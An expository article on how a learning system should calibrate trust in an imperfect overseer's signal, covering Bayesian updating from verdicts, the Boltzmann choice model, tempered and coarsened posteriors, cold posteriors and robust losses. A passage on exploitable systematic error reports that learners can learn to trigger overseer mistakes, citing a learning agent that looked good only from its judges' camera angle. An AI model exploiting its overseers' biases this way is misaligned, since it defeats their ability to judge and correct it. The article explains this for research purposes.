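# How much a learning system should trust an imperfect overseer's signal

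## An overseer's verdict as evidence

Many machine-learning systems learn from something that judges them, called an overseer. The overseer may be a person who picks the better of two chatbot answers, a test suite that passes or fails a program, or a small language model that grades the work of a larger one. The signal is whatever the learner gets from the overseer: a label, a comparison, a demonstration, an order, a correction or a reward. Overseers are useful because they are right more often than chance, but they are sometimes wrong, and the learner usually cannot tell when.

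The learner must decide how much to trust the overseer's signal. If it treats the signal as more reliable than it is, it learns the overseer's mistakes along with the overseer's knowledge. If it trusts the signal too little, it ignores correct guidance. Both failures can come from a single number, the learner's estimate of the signal's reliability, being set too high or too low.

### Ten verdicts

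An overseer compares two options, A and B, on ten separate occasions. Seven verdicts favour A and three favour B. Before they arrive, the learner already has some belief about which option is better, its prior; let it be even, 1 to 1. The learner also needs a likelihood, which is the probability it assigns to the signal under each hypothesis. Say that each verdict is right with probability p, independently of the others and whichever option is better. If A is better, the learner has seen seven right verdicts and three wrong ones, with probability p⁷(1 − p)³. If B is better, it has seen three right and seven wrong, with probability p³(1 − p)⁷. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two, and most of the factors cancel:

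posterior odds for A = prior odds × (p / (1 − p))⁴

The posterior is the belief after the signal, and the exponent 4 is A's lead, seven minus three.

Suppose the overseer's true accuracy is 0.7. A learner that knows this ends with odds of about 30 to 1 for A. A learner that assumes 0.9 ends with odds of 6561 to 1, which are more than two hundred times too high. A learner that assumes 0.55 ends with odds of 2.2 to 1, having hardly updated.

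Condorcet derived the rule for juries in the eighteenth century. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, adds the prior to it and confirms that when the jurors' accuracy is known, the strength of their verdict as evidence depends only on the margin. A jury of a thousand that splits 507 to 493 is better evidence than a unanimous jury of twelve, because its margin is fourteen votes rather than twelve. Most people balk at this, with some reason. A near-even split among a thousand jurors suggests that they are not very accurate, and the formula can't account for that because it takes their accuracy, p, as known.

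List also covers the case where accuracy depends on which response is better. Suppose an overseer is right 80% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is. This overseer favours A, so its verdicts for A are weaker evidence, and seven verdicts for A against three for B give odds of only about 4.7 to 1 that A is better. If the two rates are swapped, the same verdicts give 273 to 1, although the average accuracy is 0.7 both times. For an overseer who accepts or rejects single responses, the corresponding mistakes are false positives (accepting a wrong response) and false negatives (rejecting a right one).

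Independence is the more fragile assumption. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) concede in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that a teacher who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. Ten verdicts on that action from such a teacher carry less information than ten independent ones, and no value of p corrects for this. Statisticians call the learner's model misspecified because none of its settings match how the signal actually arises. A model with p fixed at 0.9 is misspecified too, but letting p vary easily corrects that.

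### When the degree of trust changes the decision

All three learners choose A, with confidence ranging from 69% to 99.98%. If the task is only to pick the likelier winner, and both possible mistakes are equally bad, this difference doesn't affect the choice, because any assumed accuracy above one half leads to A. The level of trust starts to matter when other considerations weigh against the verdicts.

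| Accuracy the learner assumes | Even prior | Prior 10 to 1 for B | Prior 100 to 1 for B | Lead needed for 99% confidence, from an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6561 to 1 for A | 656 to 1 for A | 66 to 1 for A | 3 |
| 0.7 (the truth) | 30 to 1 for A | 3 to 1 for A | 3.4 to 1 for B | 6 |
| 0.55 | 2.2 to 1 for A | 4.5 to 1 for B | 45 to 1 for B | 23 |

A prior that disagrees with the verdicts is one such thing. If the prior odds are 10 to 1 for B, the learner that assumes an accuracy of 0.55 stays with B when it should switch. If they are 100 to 1, ten verdicts of this quality should not overturn the prior, but the learner that assumes 0.9 switches anyway.

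Unequal harms work in much the same way. If choosing A wrongly does fifty times the harm of choosing B wrongly, the learner should choose A only when the odds that A is right are better than 50 to 1. At their true accuracy, the verdicts don't give odds that high, but the over-trusting learner chooses A anyway. If the harm is only ten times as great, the under-trusting learner errs instead, by not choosing A because it puts the odds at 2.2 to 1.

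The accuracy a learner assumes also affects when it stops asking. Suppose it keeps asking until it is 99% sure. The last column gives the lead it will require. A learner that assumes 0.9 stops at a lead of three, where it calculates an error rate of about one in 730, but at the true accuracy the rate is about one in fourteen. A learner that assumes 0.55 already has a lead of four and requires nineteen more. That takes nearly fifty further verdicts on average, while a learner that knows the true accuracy needs about five. If the verdicts come from doctors or engineers, the extra ones cost a lot and add very little. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) addresses both how to estimate reliability and when to ask. Its learner takes feedback from several trainers, estimates the reliability of each as the feedback comes in,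 and asks only about the actions it is most uncertain about. With simulated trainers, asking selectively sped up learning on most of the tasks tested.

### Policy Shaping

Erskine and colleagues were extending an older method. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, had put the ten-verdict rule to work in a learner that plays small versions of the arcade games Pac-Man and Frogger. The learner collects points from the game, and after some of its moves a teacher labels the move "right" or "wrong". It assumes that each label is correct with probability C, which Griffith and colleagues call consistency, and it computes the chance that a move is good as

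C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where Δ is the number of "right" labels for that move minus the number of "wrong" ones. With Δ = 4 and C = 0.7 this comes to 97%, the same 30 to 1 as before. The learner then combines the result with what its own play has taught it about the move, so that experience does the work of a prior. A more elaborate version of the formula covers the case in which only one move per situation can be best.

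Griffith and colleagues tested what happens when the learner assumes the wrong value for C, the teacher's consistency. A simulated teacher commented on half of the moves and was right 80% of the time, while the learner assumed a C of 1.0, 0.8 or 0.55. The learner was about as slow at 0.55 as with no teacher, but it learned faster at 1.0 than at the true value of 0.8. Griffith and colleagues therefore recommend using the closest overestimate of the true consistency in the full paper, though they recommend the closest estimate in a shorter version.

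The shorter version seems to give the better advice. The simulated teacher's mistakes were random and its comments plentiful, so the lead will have pointed the right way for most moves, and exaggerating such a lead does little harm. It did no harm to the over-trusting learner in the ten-verdict example, as long as the prior was even. The game's own points could correct the remaining errors. Griffith and colleagues warn that an overestimate can lead to a poor policy when feedback is rare. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating reliability is particularly harmful for learners that infer a reward from human behaviour.

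### The Boltzmann model of choice

A fixed accuracy is a crude description of a person. Hardly anyone errs between a good meal and a rotten one; between two good meals the choice may be close to a coin toss. The usual remedy is to give each option a reward r, a number for how good it is, and to let the chance of a right verdict grow with the difference. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that the overseer picks A over B as

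P(A over B) = exp(β·r(A)) / (exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B)))

which equals 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(A) − r(B)))). This is the Boltzmann, or noisily rational, model. Its rationality coefficient β is the measure of trust. At β = 0 the overseer chooses at random, and as β grows the overseer almost never misses the better option.

The link to the ten verdicts is short. Under this model the odds that a verdict is right are exp(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in reward, so each verdict multiplies the learner's odds by that amount. For a gap of 1, assumed accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.55 correspond to β of about 2.2, 0.85 and 0.2. Only the product of β and the gap enters the formula, which means that comparisons alone cannot separate a careful overseer from an easy question. (A learner can also turn trust down from outside the model, by raising the whole likelihood to a power below 1, the likelihood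 exponent.)

Jeon and colleagues apply the Boltzmann model to more than comparisons. They treat a demonstration as a choice among all the things the person could have demonstrated, and switching a robot off as a choice between stopping it and letting it run, which is the central situation in the off-switch game. They justify the model as the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions (in technical terms, it maximises entropy) when all one knows about a person is that their choices fall short of the best reward by some fixed amount on average. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

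*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) replies that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible, in particular random-utility models, where a person perceives each option's value with some random disturbance and picks the highest. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that a random-utility model becomes the Boltzmann model if the disturbances follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. The survey also describes a variant in which the overseer follows the Boltzmann model 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random. This overseer errs at least 5% of the time, however wide the gap in value between the two options, so no single verdict can shift the odds by more than a factor of 19.

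In all these versions, the noise favours no option, so an option becomes more likely to win only by being better. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that practitioners typically fix β as one constant, which treats every judgement as equally reliable and every error as uniform noise, whereas real judgements are biased in particular directions in particular circumstances.

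### Random, systematic and exploitable error

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability can depend on whether the response is correct but on nothing else about the question or the response. A tired examiner who occasionally enters a mark in the wrong row makes errors of this kind. They affect good and bad scripts alike, and they average out over enough scripts.

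A systematic error recurs whenever some feature is present. Horter and colleagues describe a physician who sees asthma on a patient's chart, anchors on it, and discounts signs of heart failure. Asking the same physician again will probably bring the same answer. Automatic overseers also make systematic errors. Cederborg and colleagues compared 26 human teachers with an "oracle", a program that knew one winning way to play Pac-Man. The learner scored higher with the humans, averaging 462 against 444 on one board and 413 against 372 on another. The oracle had marked down good moves that belonged to a winning strategy other than its own.

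A systematic error is exploitable when it works in the learner's favour and the learner can bring it about often enough to be rewarded for it. A pupil who notices that a teacher gives high marks to confident essays can start writing confidently about books he has not read. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people who judge chatbot answers favour assertiveness over factual accuracy, which is harder to check, and they describe a learning agent whose behaviour looked good only from the camera angle its human judges had. Egashira and colleagues stress that the rate of random error stays constant during training, while the rate of systematic error can change because the learner may learn to trigger the mistake or avoid it. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their number.

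Shared biases make it harder to infer labellers' reliability from how often they agree. Kaufmann and colleagues report a project in which human labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If each question had one right answer and the labellers erred independently, that would imply an individual accuracy of about 84%. But if they all favour confident prose, they can still agree 73% of the time while being much less accurate.

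Trusting the overseer less also slows the effect of a consistent bias without reversing it. Suppose that A is better but B is longer, and that the overseer's preference for length sends 70% of the verdicts to B. After thirty verdicts, B leads by about twelve. A learner that starts with an even prior and assumes the overseer is 70% accurate, which may well be its true average over all questions, now puts the odds at about 26,000 to 1 in favor of B. If the learner assumes 55% accuracy instead, the odds are still 11 to 1 in favor of B, and thirty more verdicts will take them past 120 to 1. To correct the error, the learner needs either evidence from another source or a model in which length can sway the overseer.

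## Raising the likelihood to a power

The learner in the ten-verdict example could lower its trust by assuming a lower accuracy. It can also leave the assumed accuracy alone and raise the whole likelihood to a power η, the likelihood exponent:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

At η = 1 this is Bayes's rule. At η = 0 the likelihood becomes 1 under every hypothesis, so the learner keeps its prior. Statisticians also call the result a power, fractional or generalised posterior, and many call η the learning rate.

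The learner that assumed an accuracy of 0.9 multiplied its odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 for each verdict in A's lead, but at the true accuracy of 0.7 the factor should have been 7/3. An exponent η turns the 9 into 9^η, so the right exponent solves 9^η = 7/3, which gives η ≈ 0.39. This lowers the odds from 6561:1 to the correct 30:1, and the same exponent gives the correct odds for any other split of the verdicts. The learner that assumed 0.55 trusted the overseer too little, so it needs an exponent of about 4.2.

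With only two hypotheses, changing the exponent has the same effect as changing the assumed accuracy. The effects differ when the learner estimates a quantity, such as how much better A is than B under the Boltzmann model. If seven verdicts out of ten favor A, the best fit is where β times the gap in reward is 0.85. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 doubles the best-fitting gap, from 0.85 to 1.7, because a noisier overseer needs a bigger difference to be right 70% of the time. Lowering the exponent η leaves the best-fitting gap unchanged but makes the learner less sure of it.

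### A derivation that needs no true model

Bayes's rule is a theorem about probabilities, and a likelihood raised to the power 0.39 is in general no longer a probability of anything. So why should anyone update with it? Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, derive the update from a decision problem instead. Of all the beliefs ν that the learner could hold after seeing the data, it should choose the one that minimises

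η × (expected loss under ν) + KL(ν, prior)

The loss measures how badly a hypothesis fits the data. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(ν/prior) under the new belief ν. It is zero when ν equals the prior and grows as ν moves away from it. The exponent sets the weight of the loss relative to the divergence.

When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the best ν is the tempered posterior. The ten verdicts show how. Let q be the learner's belief that A is better, starting from one half. For the learner that assumes an accuracy of 0.9, the loss is −log(0.9⁷ × 0.1³) = 7.65 if A is better and −log(0.9³ × 0.1⁷) = 16.43 if B is. It therefore minimises

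η × (7.65q + 16.43(1 − q)) + q log(2q) + (1 − q) log(2(1 − q))

Setting the derivative to zero gives log(q/(1 − q)) = 8.79η. The odds are e^(8.79η), which is 6561 at η = 1 and about 30 at η = 0.39. In general, the quantity to minimise equals the KL divergence between ν and the tempered posterior, plus a constant, so it is smallest when ν equals the tempered posterior.

Bissiri and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of divergences, the KL divergence is the only penalty that leaves the learner with the same final belief whether it takes the data all at once or in batches.

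The derivation does not determine η. Bissiri and colleagues treat 1 as the standard value when the loss is a negative log-likelihood, even if the model is wrong. For other losses the scale is arbitrary, so someone has to choose η. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) limits the choice by adding that anyone who updates this way should be prepared to offer bets at the resulting odds.

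### Correlated verdicts as a smaller sample

The log-likelihood is a sum over verdicts, so multiplying it by η is the same as counting each verdict as η of a verdict. When η is 0.39, ten verdicts count as about four.

This reading gives the exponent its clearest use. Suppose a clerk enters every verdict twice. Twenty records then carry the information of ten verdicts, and η = 1/2 repairs the damage exactly. A teacher who tends to repeat a mistake, the case that worried Cederborg and colleagues, is a milder version. If any two verdicts have correlation ρ, then by a standard formula from survey sampling n of them are worth

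n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, at least for estimating an average. With ρ = 0.1, ten verdicts count as 5.3, and a thousand count as 9.9. The matching exponent is 0.53 for the ten and about 0.01 for the thousand.

*Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) describes a similar method that statisticians use to model maps and time series. They take simplified pieces of the likelihood that leave out most of the dependence in the data, raise each piece to a chosen power, and multiply the results.

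### What a misspecified posterior converges to

When the learner's model is misspecified, its posterior concentrates, under fairly mild conditions, on the setting whose predictions are closest to the real data in KL divergence. Jewson (2026) reviews this result in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. For the earlier learner with accuracy fixed at 0.9, "A is better" predicts that 90% of verdicts will favour A, and "B is better" predicts 10%. If the real figure is 70%, the divergences are 0.15 and 1.03, and the log odds for A grow on average by the difference, 0.88 per verdict.

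This learner ends up certain that A is better, and it happens to be right. With the overseer who prefers longer answers, the same calculation makes the learner certain that the worse answer is better. An exponent multiplies the 0.88 by η, which changes how quickly the learner becomes certain but normally not which answer it favors. Bochkina reports an exception from simulations in which the ordinary posterior settled on a blend of wrong models instead of the closest single model. SafeBayes, a method for choosing the exponent from data, addresses such cases.

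The posterior also tends to be too narrow. In the example where the clerk entered each verdict twice, the learner might estimate how often the overseer picks A. From 100 records, 70 of them for A, it computes a standard deviation of 0.046. But the records contain only 50 separate verdicts, so the estimate varies from one batch to the next with a standard deviation of 0.065. An interval that should contain the true rate 95% of the time contains it about 83% of the time.

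In general, let D be the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, and V the variance of its slope from one sample to another. The ordinary posterior has variance 1/D in large samples, while the estimate's actual variance is V/D². The two are equal when V = D, which a correct model guarantees. A tempered posterior has variance 1/(ηD), so setting η = D/V makes it match the estimate's actual variance. For the clerk's records, V is twice D, so η is again one half.

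With several parameters, D and V become matrices. Jewson points out that a single exponent then cannot, in general, correct the uncertainty about every parameter. If the clerk duplicates verdicts about medicine but not those about cooking, an exponent of one half corrects the uncertainty in the medical estimates but makes the cooking estimates more uncertain than they should be.

### An error that all the verdicts share

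Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the overseer has misunderstood the question, and so picks the worse option as regularly as it would otherwise have picked the better one. All its verdicts share the misunderstanding. However many arrive, they cannot show whether it has happened, so from an even prior the odds for A should never pass 0.8 to 0.2, which is 4 to 1. If x is the odds that ordinary Bayes would give, the correct odds are

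(0.8x + 0.2) / (0.2x + 0.8)

and this approaches 4 as x grows. Any fixed positive exponent breaks the limit sooner or later, because a number that grows exponentially still does so when raised to a fixed power. The table gives the odds for A when 70% of the verdicts favour A and the learner assumes an accuracy of 0.7 apart from the possible misunderstanding. Its last column anticipates a method described below.

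| Verdicts | Ordinary Bayes | Fixed exponent of 0.37 | Shared error in the model | Shrinking exponent (α = 4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 280,000 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 1000 | 10¹⁴⁷ | 3 × 10⁵⁴ | 4.0 | 4.0 |

An exponent of 0.37 is almost exactly right for ten verdicts but far too large for a hundred. A much smaller exponent only delays the error. At 0.01, the odds pass 4 to 1 after about 410 verdicts. The error matters most when the learner's prior conflicts with the overseer's verdicts. If the prior odds are 10 to 1 for B, no number of verdicts from this overseer should bring them below 2.5 to 1 for B, yet with an exponent of 0.37 the learner stops favoring B after about twenty.

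### The coarsened posterior

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose an exponent that shrinks as data accumulate. They imagine clean data that follow the model exactly but that nobody gets to see; what the learner sees is a slightly corrupted copy. It would then be a mistake to condition on the clean data being equal to the observed data. The learner conditions instead on the clean data lying within some distance of them, where the distance is the KL divergence between the two sets of frequencies. Nobody knows how large the corruption is, so Miller and Dunson give the allowed distance an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The result, which they call a coarsened posterior, is approximately a tempered posterior with

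η = 1 / (1 + n/α)

When there are few observations, η is close to 1. As n grows, the n observations count as only ηn observations, a number that never exceeds α. The formula for ηn is nearly the same as the one for correlated verdicts, with α in place of 1/ρ.

Their simplest example tests whether an experiment succeeds exactly half the time. They want to tolerate a corruption of about 0.02 in the success rate, so they set α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1250. When the data have a success rate of 0.51, the ordinary posterior favours one half at first, but its probability for one half goes to zero as the sample grows. The coarsened posterior's probability for one half stays high, at about 96% by their formula, however large the sample. When the rate is 0.56, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior gives one half a probability of less than 1%, as it should. An overseer who compares two equally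 good answers and picks whichever comes first 51% of the time would produce data like those in the 0.51 case. After a hundred thousand such verdicts, an ordinary Bayesian learner would conclude that the answers differ in quality.

A learner can either coarsen or model the shared error explicitly. In the table, coarsening with α = 4.1 makes the odds level off at 4 to 1 when verdicts split 70 to 30. But α limits only how many verdicts count, and the odds also depend on how one-sided they are. If a thousand verdicts all favour A, the same α allows odds of about 32 to 1, while the explicit model keeps them at 4 to 1. The explicit model also represents where the doubt comes from. A second overseer with its own independent 20% chance of misunderstanding could bring the odds to 16 to 1, so a learner with the explicit model would ask one. Coarsening treats the second overseer's verdicts like further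 verdicts from the first.

Miller and Dunson say that if the corruption is easy to model, modelling it is the most sensible approach. They offer coarsening for the many cases in which people can guess roughly how large the corruption is but not what it looks like. Even then, if the data turn out cleaner than expected, the posterior stays vaguer than it needs to be. In experiments reported in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026) found that coarsening was robust in many scenarios but failed in some simple ones. They also object that it lacks formal guarantees and can take dozens of simulation runs to tune. And because η depends on n, the learner can't use its current posterior as the prior for the next update. It must keep all the verdicts and recompute the posterior from scratch, which gives up the instalment property that singled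 out the KL divergence.

### Predictions and confidence

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) found that once the sample is moderately large, the exponent hardly affects predictions. They prove this for exponents in any fixed range above zero, provided the posterior concentrates as data come in, and the theorem doesn't require the model to be correct. The posterior's predictions then approach those of the single best-fitting setting, whatever the exponent. In one simulation, they drew data from a bell curve a thousand times and tried exponents from 0.01 to 100, and predictive accuracy barely changed.

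After a hundred verdicts, seventy of them for A, the learner that assumes an accuracy of 0.9 gives A odds of about 10³⁸ to 1 with an exponent of 1 and about 10¹⁵ to 1 with an exponent of 0.39. With either exponent it is almost certain of A, so it predicts that the next verdict will favour A with probability 0.9, although the real frequency is 0.7. McLatchie and colleagues conclude more generally that tempering does not correct the miscalibrated predictions of a wrong model.

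A sufficiently extreme exponent can repair a misspecified model's predictions, but it can also leave the learner far too uncertain about the quantity it is estimating. In *Diagnosing model misspecification and performing generalized Bayes' updates via probabilistic classifiers*, Thomas and Corander (2019) tested a model that assumed measurements had a standard deviation of 0.1 around an unknown mean, when the real figure was 3.01. With a thousand measurements, the exponent that predicted best was about one in a million. It kept the learner so uncertain about the mean that its predictions spread out enough to match the data. To express the right uncertainty about the mean, the exponent would have to be about a thousand times larger. A model with an adjustable standard deviation would have got both the predictions and the uncertainty about the mean right.

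The exponent still changes confidence, meaning the odds between hypotheses and the width of intervals. Decisions can depend on these, as they did in the ten-verdict example, so a result about predictions doesn't justify ignoring η. In small samples η affects predictions too, and McLatchie and colleagues still saw an effect with a hundred yes-or-no observations. They also warn against using their theorem to argue for very large exponents, because a learner that trusts only the best-fitting setting will, after a short run of failures, predict failure for ever.

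### Exponents above 1

The theorem doesn't cover coarsened posteriors, which never concentrate, or Bayesian neural networks, where exponents above 1 often help. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that these averages often predict better when the posterior is sharpened by raising it to a power above 1. They called this the cold posterior effect because physicists write the exponent as 1/T, where T is a temperature, so a larger exponent means a lower temperature. Sharpening the posterior raises the prior to the same power as the likelihood. With the usual bell-shaped priors, this is equivalent to tempering the likelihood and changing the width of the prior. If the model were right and the calculation exact, sharpening should make predictions worse.

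*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) attributes much of the cold posterior effect to how the labels are collected. The people who assemble standard image collections throw out ambiguous pictures. In Aitchison's simplified account, S people label each picture independently, and it enters the collection only if they all agree. If one person gives a label with probability p, all S give it with probability p^S. Each recorded label therefore stands for S agreeing labels, so the likelihood should have an exponent of about S rather than 1.

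Aitchison tested several of the account's predictions. About fifty people had labelled each of 10,000 pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection. A network trained on one label per picture gained a great deal from sharpening, while a network trained on all fifty gained very little. With photographs of galaxies, sharpening changed the error rate by a factor of about three on pictures that volunteers had agreed about, but by only about 20% on a random selection. When Aitchison replaced some labels with random ones, the advantage of a high exponent shrank and eventually reversed. This last experiment is the most informative about trust because it varies the reliability of the signal directly, and the best exponent changes with it.

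Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, reach a similar diagnosis from the likelihood alone. The standard classification likelihood allows for many wrong labels. With a hundred classes and no other information, seeing one label raises the expected probability of that class only to 2/101, or about 2%. On datasets with hardly any wrong labels, this means too little trust in the labels, and an exponent above 1 corrects it. Kapoor and colleagues also proposed a likelihood with an explicit parameter for label noise, which did as well as tempering or better without an exponent.

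Careful labels can't be the whole explanation. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) tested CIFAR-10 and a collection of photographed house numbers, both curated. They found no effect when they trained only on the original pictures. It appeared when they added data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies such as mirror images. Kapoor and colleagues reply that augmentation softens the likelihood, so a high exponent only restores what augmentation took away. But Noci and colleagues also produced the effect without augmentation, by training on fewer pictures. That points to a poor prior, since a prior has more influence when data are scarce. Noci and colleagues don't expect to find a single cause or a simple fix.

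*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that misspecification causes the cold posterior effect only when the ordinary posterior underfits, that is, follows the training data too loosely. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) traces the effect to a common way of approximating posteriors, which can make predictions too spread out. A suitable temperature below 1 then recovers the predictions of the exact posterior. The effect also occurs outside image classification. In *Priors Matter* (2025), Bayesian agents learning small arcade games scored higher at lower temperatures. So if a network does best with an exponent of 5, its labels may be very reliable, or the exponent may be compensating for a bad prior or a poor approximation of the posterior.

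### Discounting single signals

An exponent discounts every signal by the same factor, even if only one of them is bad. Suppose five people rate an answer out of ten, and the learner receives 6, 7, 7, 8 and 70 because the last person left out a decimal point. With a bell-curve likelihood and a vague prior, the learner's estimate is the mean, 19.6. An exponent of 0.39 keeps the estimate at 19.6 and widens the interval around it.

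The problem comes from the loss. Jewson explains that the negative log-likelihood grows without limit as the probability of an observation goes to zero, so a single observation that the model considers nearly impossible can outweigh the rest. Robust losses limit this influence, and the derivation by Bissiri and colleagues applies to them just as it does to a log-likelihood. Huber's loss is the squared error for small deviations and grows linearly for large ones. If the change comes at a deviation of one point, the estimate for the five ratings is 7.3. Tukey's loss is constant beyond a certain distance, so the 70 no longer affects the estimate.

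Some likelihoods have the same effect within ordinary Bayes as raising the likelihood to a power. For example, statisticians have long replaced the bell curve with a curve that gives extreme values more probability. The variant of the Boltzmann model in which the overseer sometimes answers at random works the same way.

Robust losses usually waste some information when the original model is correct. They also still need an η to set their scale, because doubling a loss doesn't change which estimate is best but does change how confident the learner becomes. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) connects robust losses with coarsening. Its method gives each data point its own weight, and in large samples this approximately maximises a coarsened likelihood that uses total variation distance instead of KL divergence.

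All these methods identify a bad signal by its disagreement with the others. That works for an isolated error such as a missing decimal point, but when 70% of the verdicts favour the longer and worse answer, the correct 30% look like outliers.

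## What the learner falls back on when it trusts less

A learner that discounts its overseer still has to act on some belief, and the less the signals count, the more of that belief comes from the prior. For any exponent η above zero,

prior × likelihood^η = (prior^(1/η) × likelihood)^η

Raising a curve to a power changes how sharp its peak is, but not where the peak lies. So a learner that lowers the exponent on the likelihood from 1 to one half reaches the same best guess as a learner that keeps the full likelihood and squares its prior. Discounting the signal is therefore equivalent to strengthening the prior, except in how confident the learner ends up, so trusting the signal too little is only as safe as the prior.

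### A normal example

Suppose the learner wants to know how much better A is than B, on a scale where 0 means equally good. Its prior is a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Four signals arrive, each equal to the true value plus normal noise of variance 1, and they average 2. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the signals' average, in which the prior has weight 1 and the signals together have weight 4η:

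posterior mean = (prior mean + 4η × 2) / (1 + 4η)

| Exponent η | Share of the weight on the prior | Posterior mean if the prior mean is 0 | Posterior mean if the prior mean is −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | −3 |

The learner could also have reached the estimate of 1.0 at full trust by narrowing its prior from a variance of 1 to 0.25. It would then have been more confident, with a posterior variance of 0.125 instead of 0.5. Engineers usually penalise a neural network for large weights, which works like a normal prior centred on zero. According to engineers' folklore that Aitchison mentions, the penalty that performs best tends to be weaker than Bayes's rule suggests. By the same equivalence, weakening the prior gives the same best guess as raising the exponent on the labels.

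Whether the discount helps depends on the true value. With a prior mean of 0, an exponent of 0.25 beats full trust only if the true value is below 1.3. With a prior mean of −3 and a true value of 2, full trust misses by 1, while the discounting learner misses by 2.5 and concludes that B is better. If the prior is flat, the estimate stays at 2 for every positive exponent. The discount then lowers the learner's confidence without protecting it from the overseer's errors, which is why it could not help the learner whose overseer preferred longer answers.

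More signals usually correct a bad prior, because the prior's share of the weight falls to 1/(1 + nη) after n signals. Jewson contrasts this with a misspecified likelihood, whose effects more data generally can't remove. A coarsened posterior limits the correction, because all the signals together never count as more than α signals. In this example, the prior therefore always keeps at least 1/(1 + α) of the weight. With α = 4, that is at least a fifth, even after a million signals.

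A learner with several sources can discount some of them and keep the rest at full weight. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) does this for drug trials that take their comparison group from elsewhere. It raises the likelihood of two published sources to powers of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and leaves the likelihood of a third study unchanged. As the published sources lose weight, the third study and the prior gain influence. In language model fine-tuning, the starting model serves as the prior.

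### Ten verdicts against a strong prior

With the same seven verdicts for A and three for B, but prior odds of 50 to 1 against A, the learner that assumes an accuracy of 0.9 ends at 131 to 1 for A and picks A. The learner that assumes the true accuracy, 0.7, ends at 1.7 to 1 for B, and the learner that assumes 0.55 ends at 22 to 1 for B, so both pick B.

If the prior is correct, A is the better option in one of every 51 such cases. After verdicts like these, that rises to 37%, so B is still the right choice, and the over-trusting learner does better only 37% of the time by picking A. But suppose the prior is left over from another task, and on this one A is better half the time. After the same verdicts, A is better 97% of the time. The over-trusting learner picks it, and the learner that knows the overseer's exact accuracy does not. B stops being the right choice once the true odds against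 A fall below about 30 to 1, so a prior that overstates those odds by a factor of 1.7 is enough to make the calibrated learner choose wrongly.

The calibrated and under-trusting learners both pick B, but the calibrated learner would switch to A if A's lead grew by one, to five. The under-trusting learner would not switch until the lead reached twenty.

### Ranges over a class of priors

Nobody can seriously claim that the odds against an event are 50 to 1 rather than 40 to 1. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, quote Bruno de Finetti, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, who held that any opinion is only vaguely acceptable and that one should also learn what happens when the initial opinion changes within reason. Statisticians call this check prior sensitivity analysis. According to Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2026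 draft guidance on Bayesian methods calls for drug companies to show that a trial's conclusions hold under other priors.

Global methods take a whole class of priors and report the range of answers. The best-known class comes from Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*. It contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

where π₀ is the prior that the analyst wrote down, ε is the amount of error the analyst thinks possible in it, and q is a contamination, which may be any distribution from some permitted set.

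For the ten verdicts, π₀ gives A a probability of 1/51. If ε is 5% and q can be anything, the prior probability of A ranges from 1.9% to 6.9%, and the calibrated learner's posterior probability of A ranges from 36% to 69%. An ε of 1.3% is enough to overturn its choice of B. Had the verdicts gone seven to three for B, the posterior probability of A would have ranged from 0.06% to 0.25%. In *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, Pericchi (1998) says that answers from such classes generally become less precise when the data and the prior disagree.

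When the range straddles one half, the learner can use a rule by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, described by Watson and Holmes. Under this rule, the learner judges each action by its expected loss under the least favourable prior in the class. Here A is wrong at most 64% of the time and B at most 69%, so the learner picks A, and being cautious about the prior has moved it towards the overseer.

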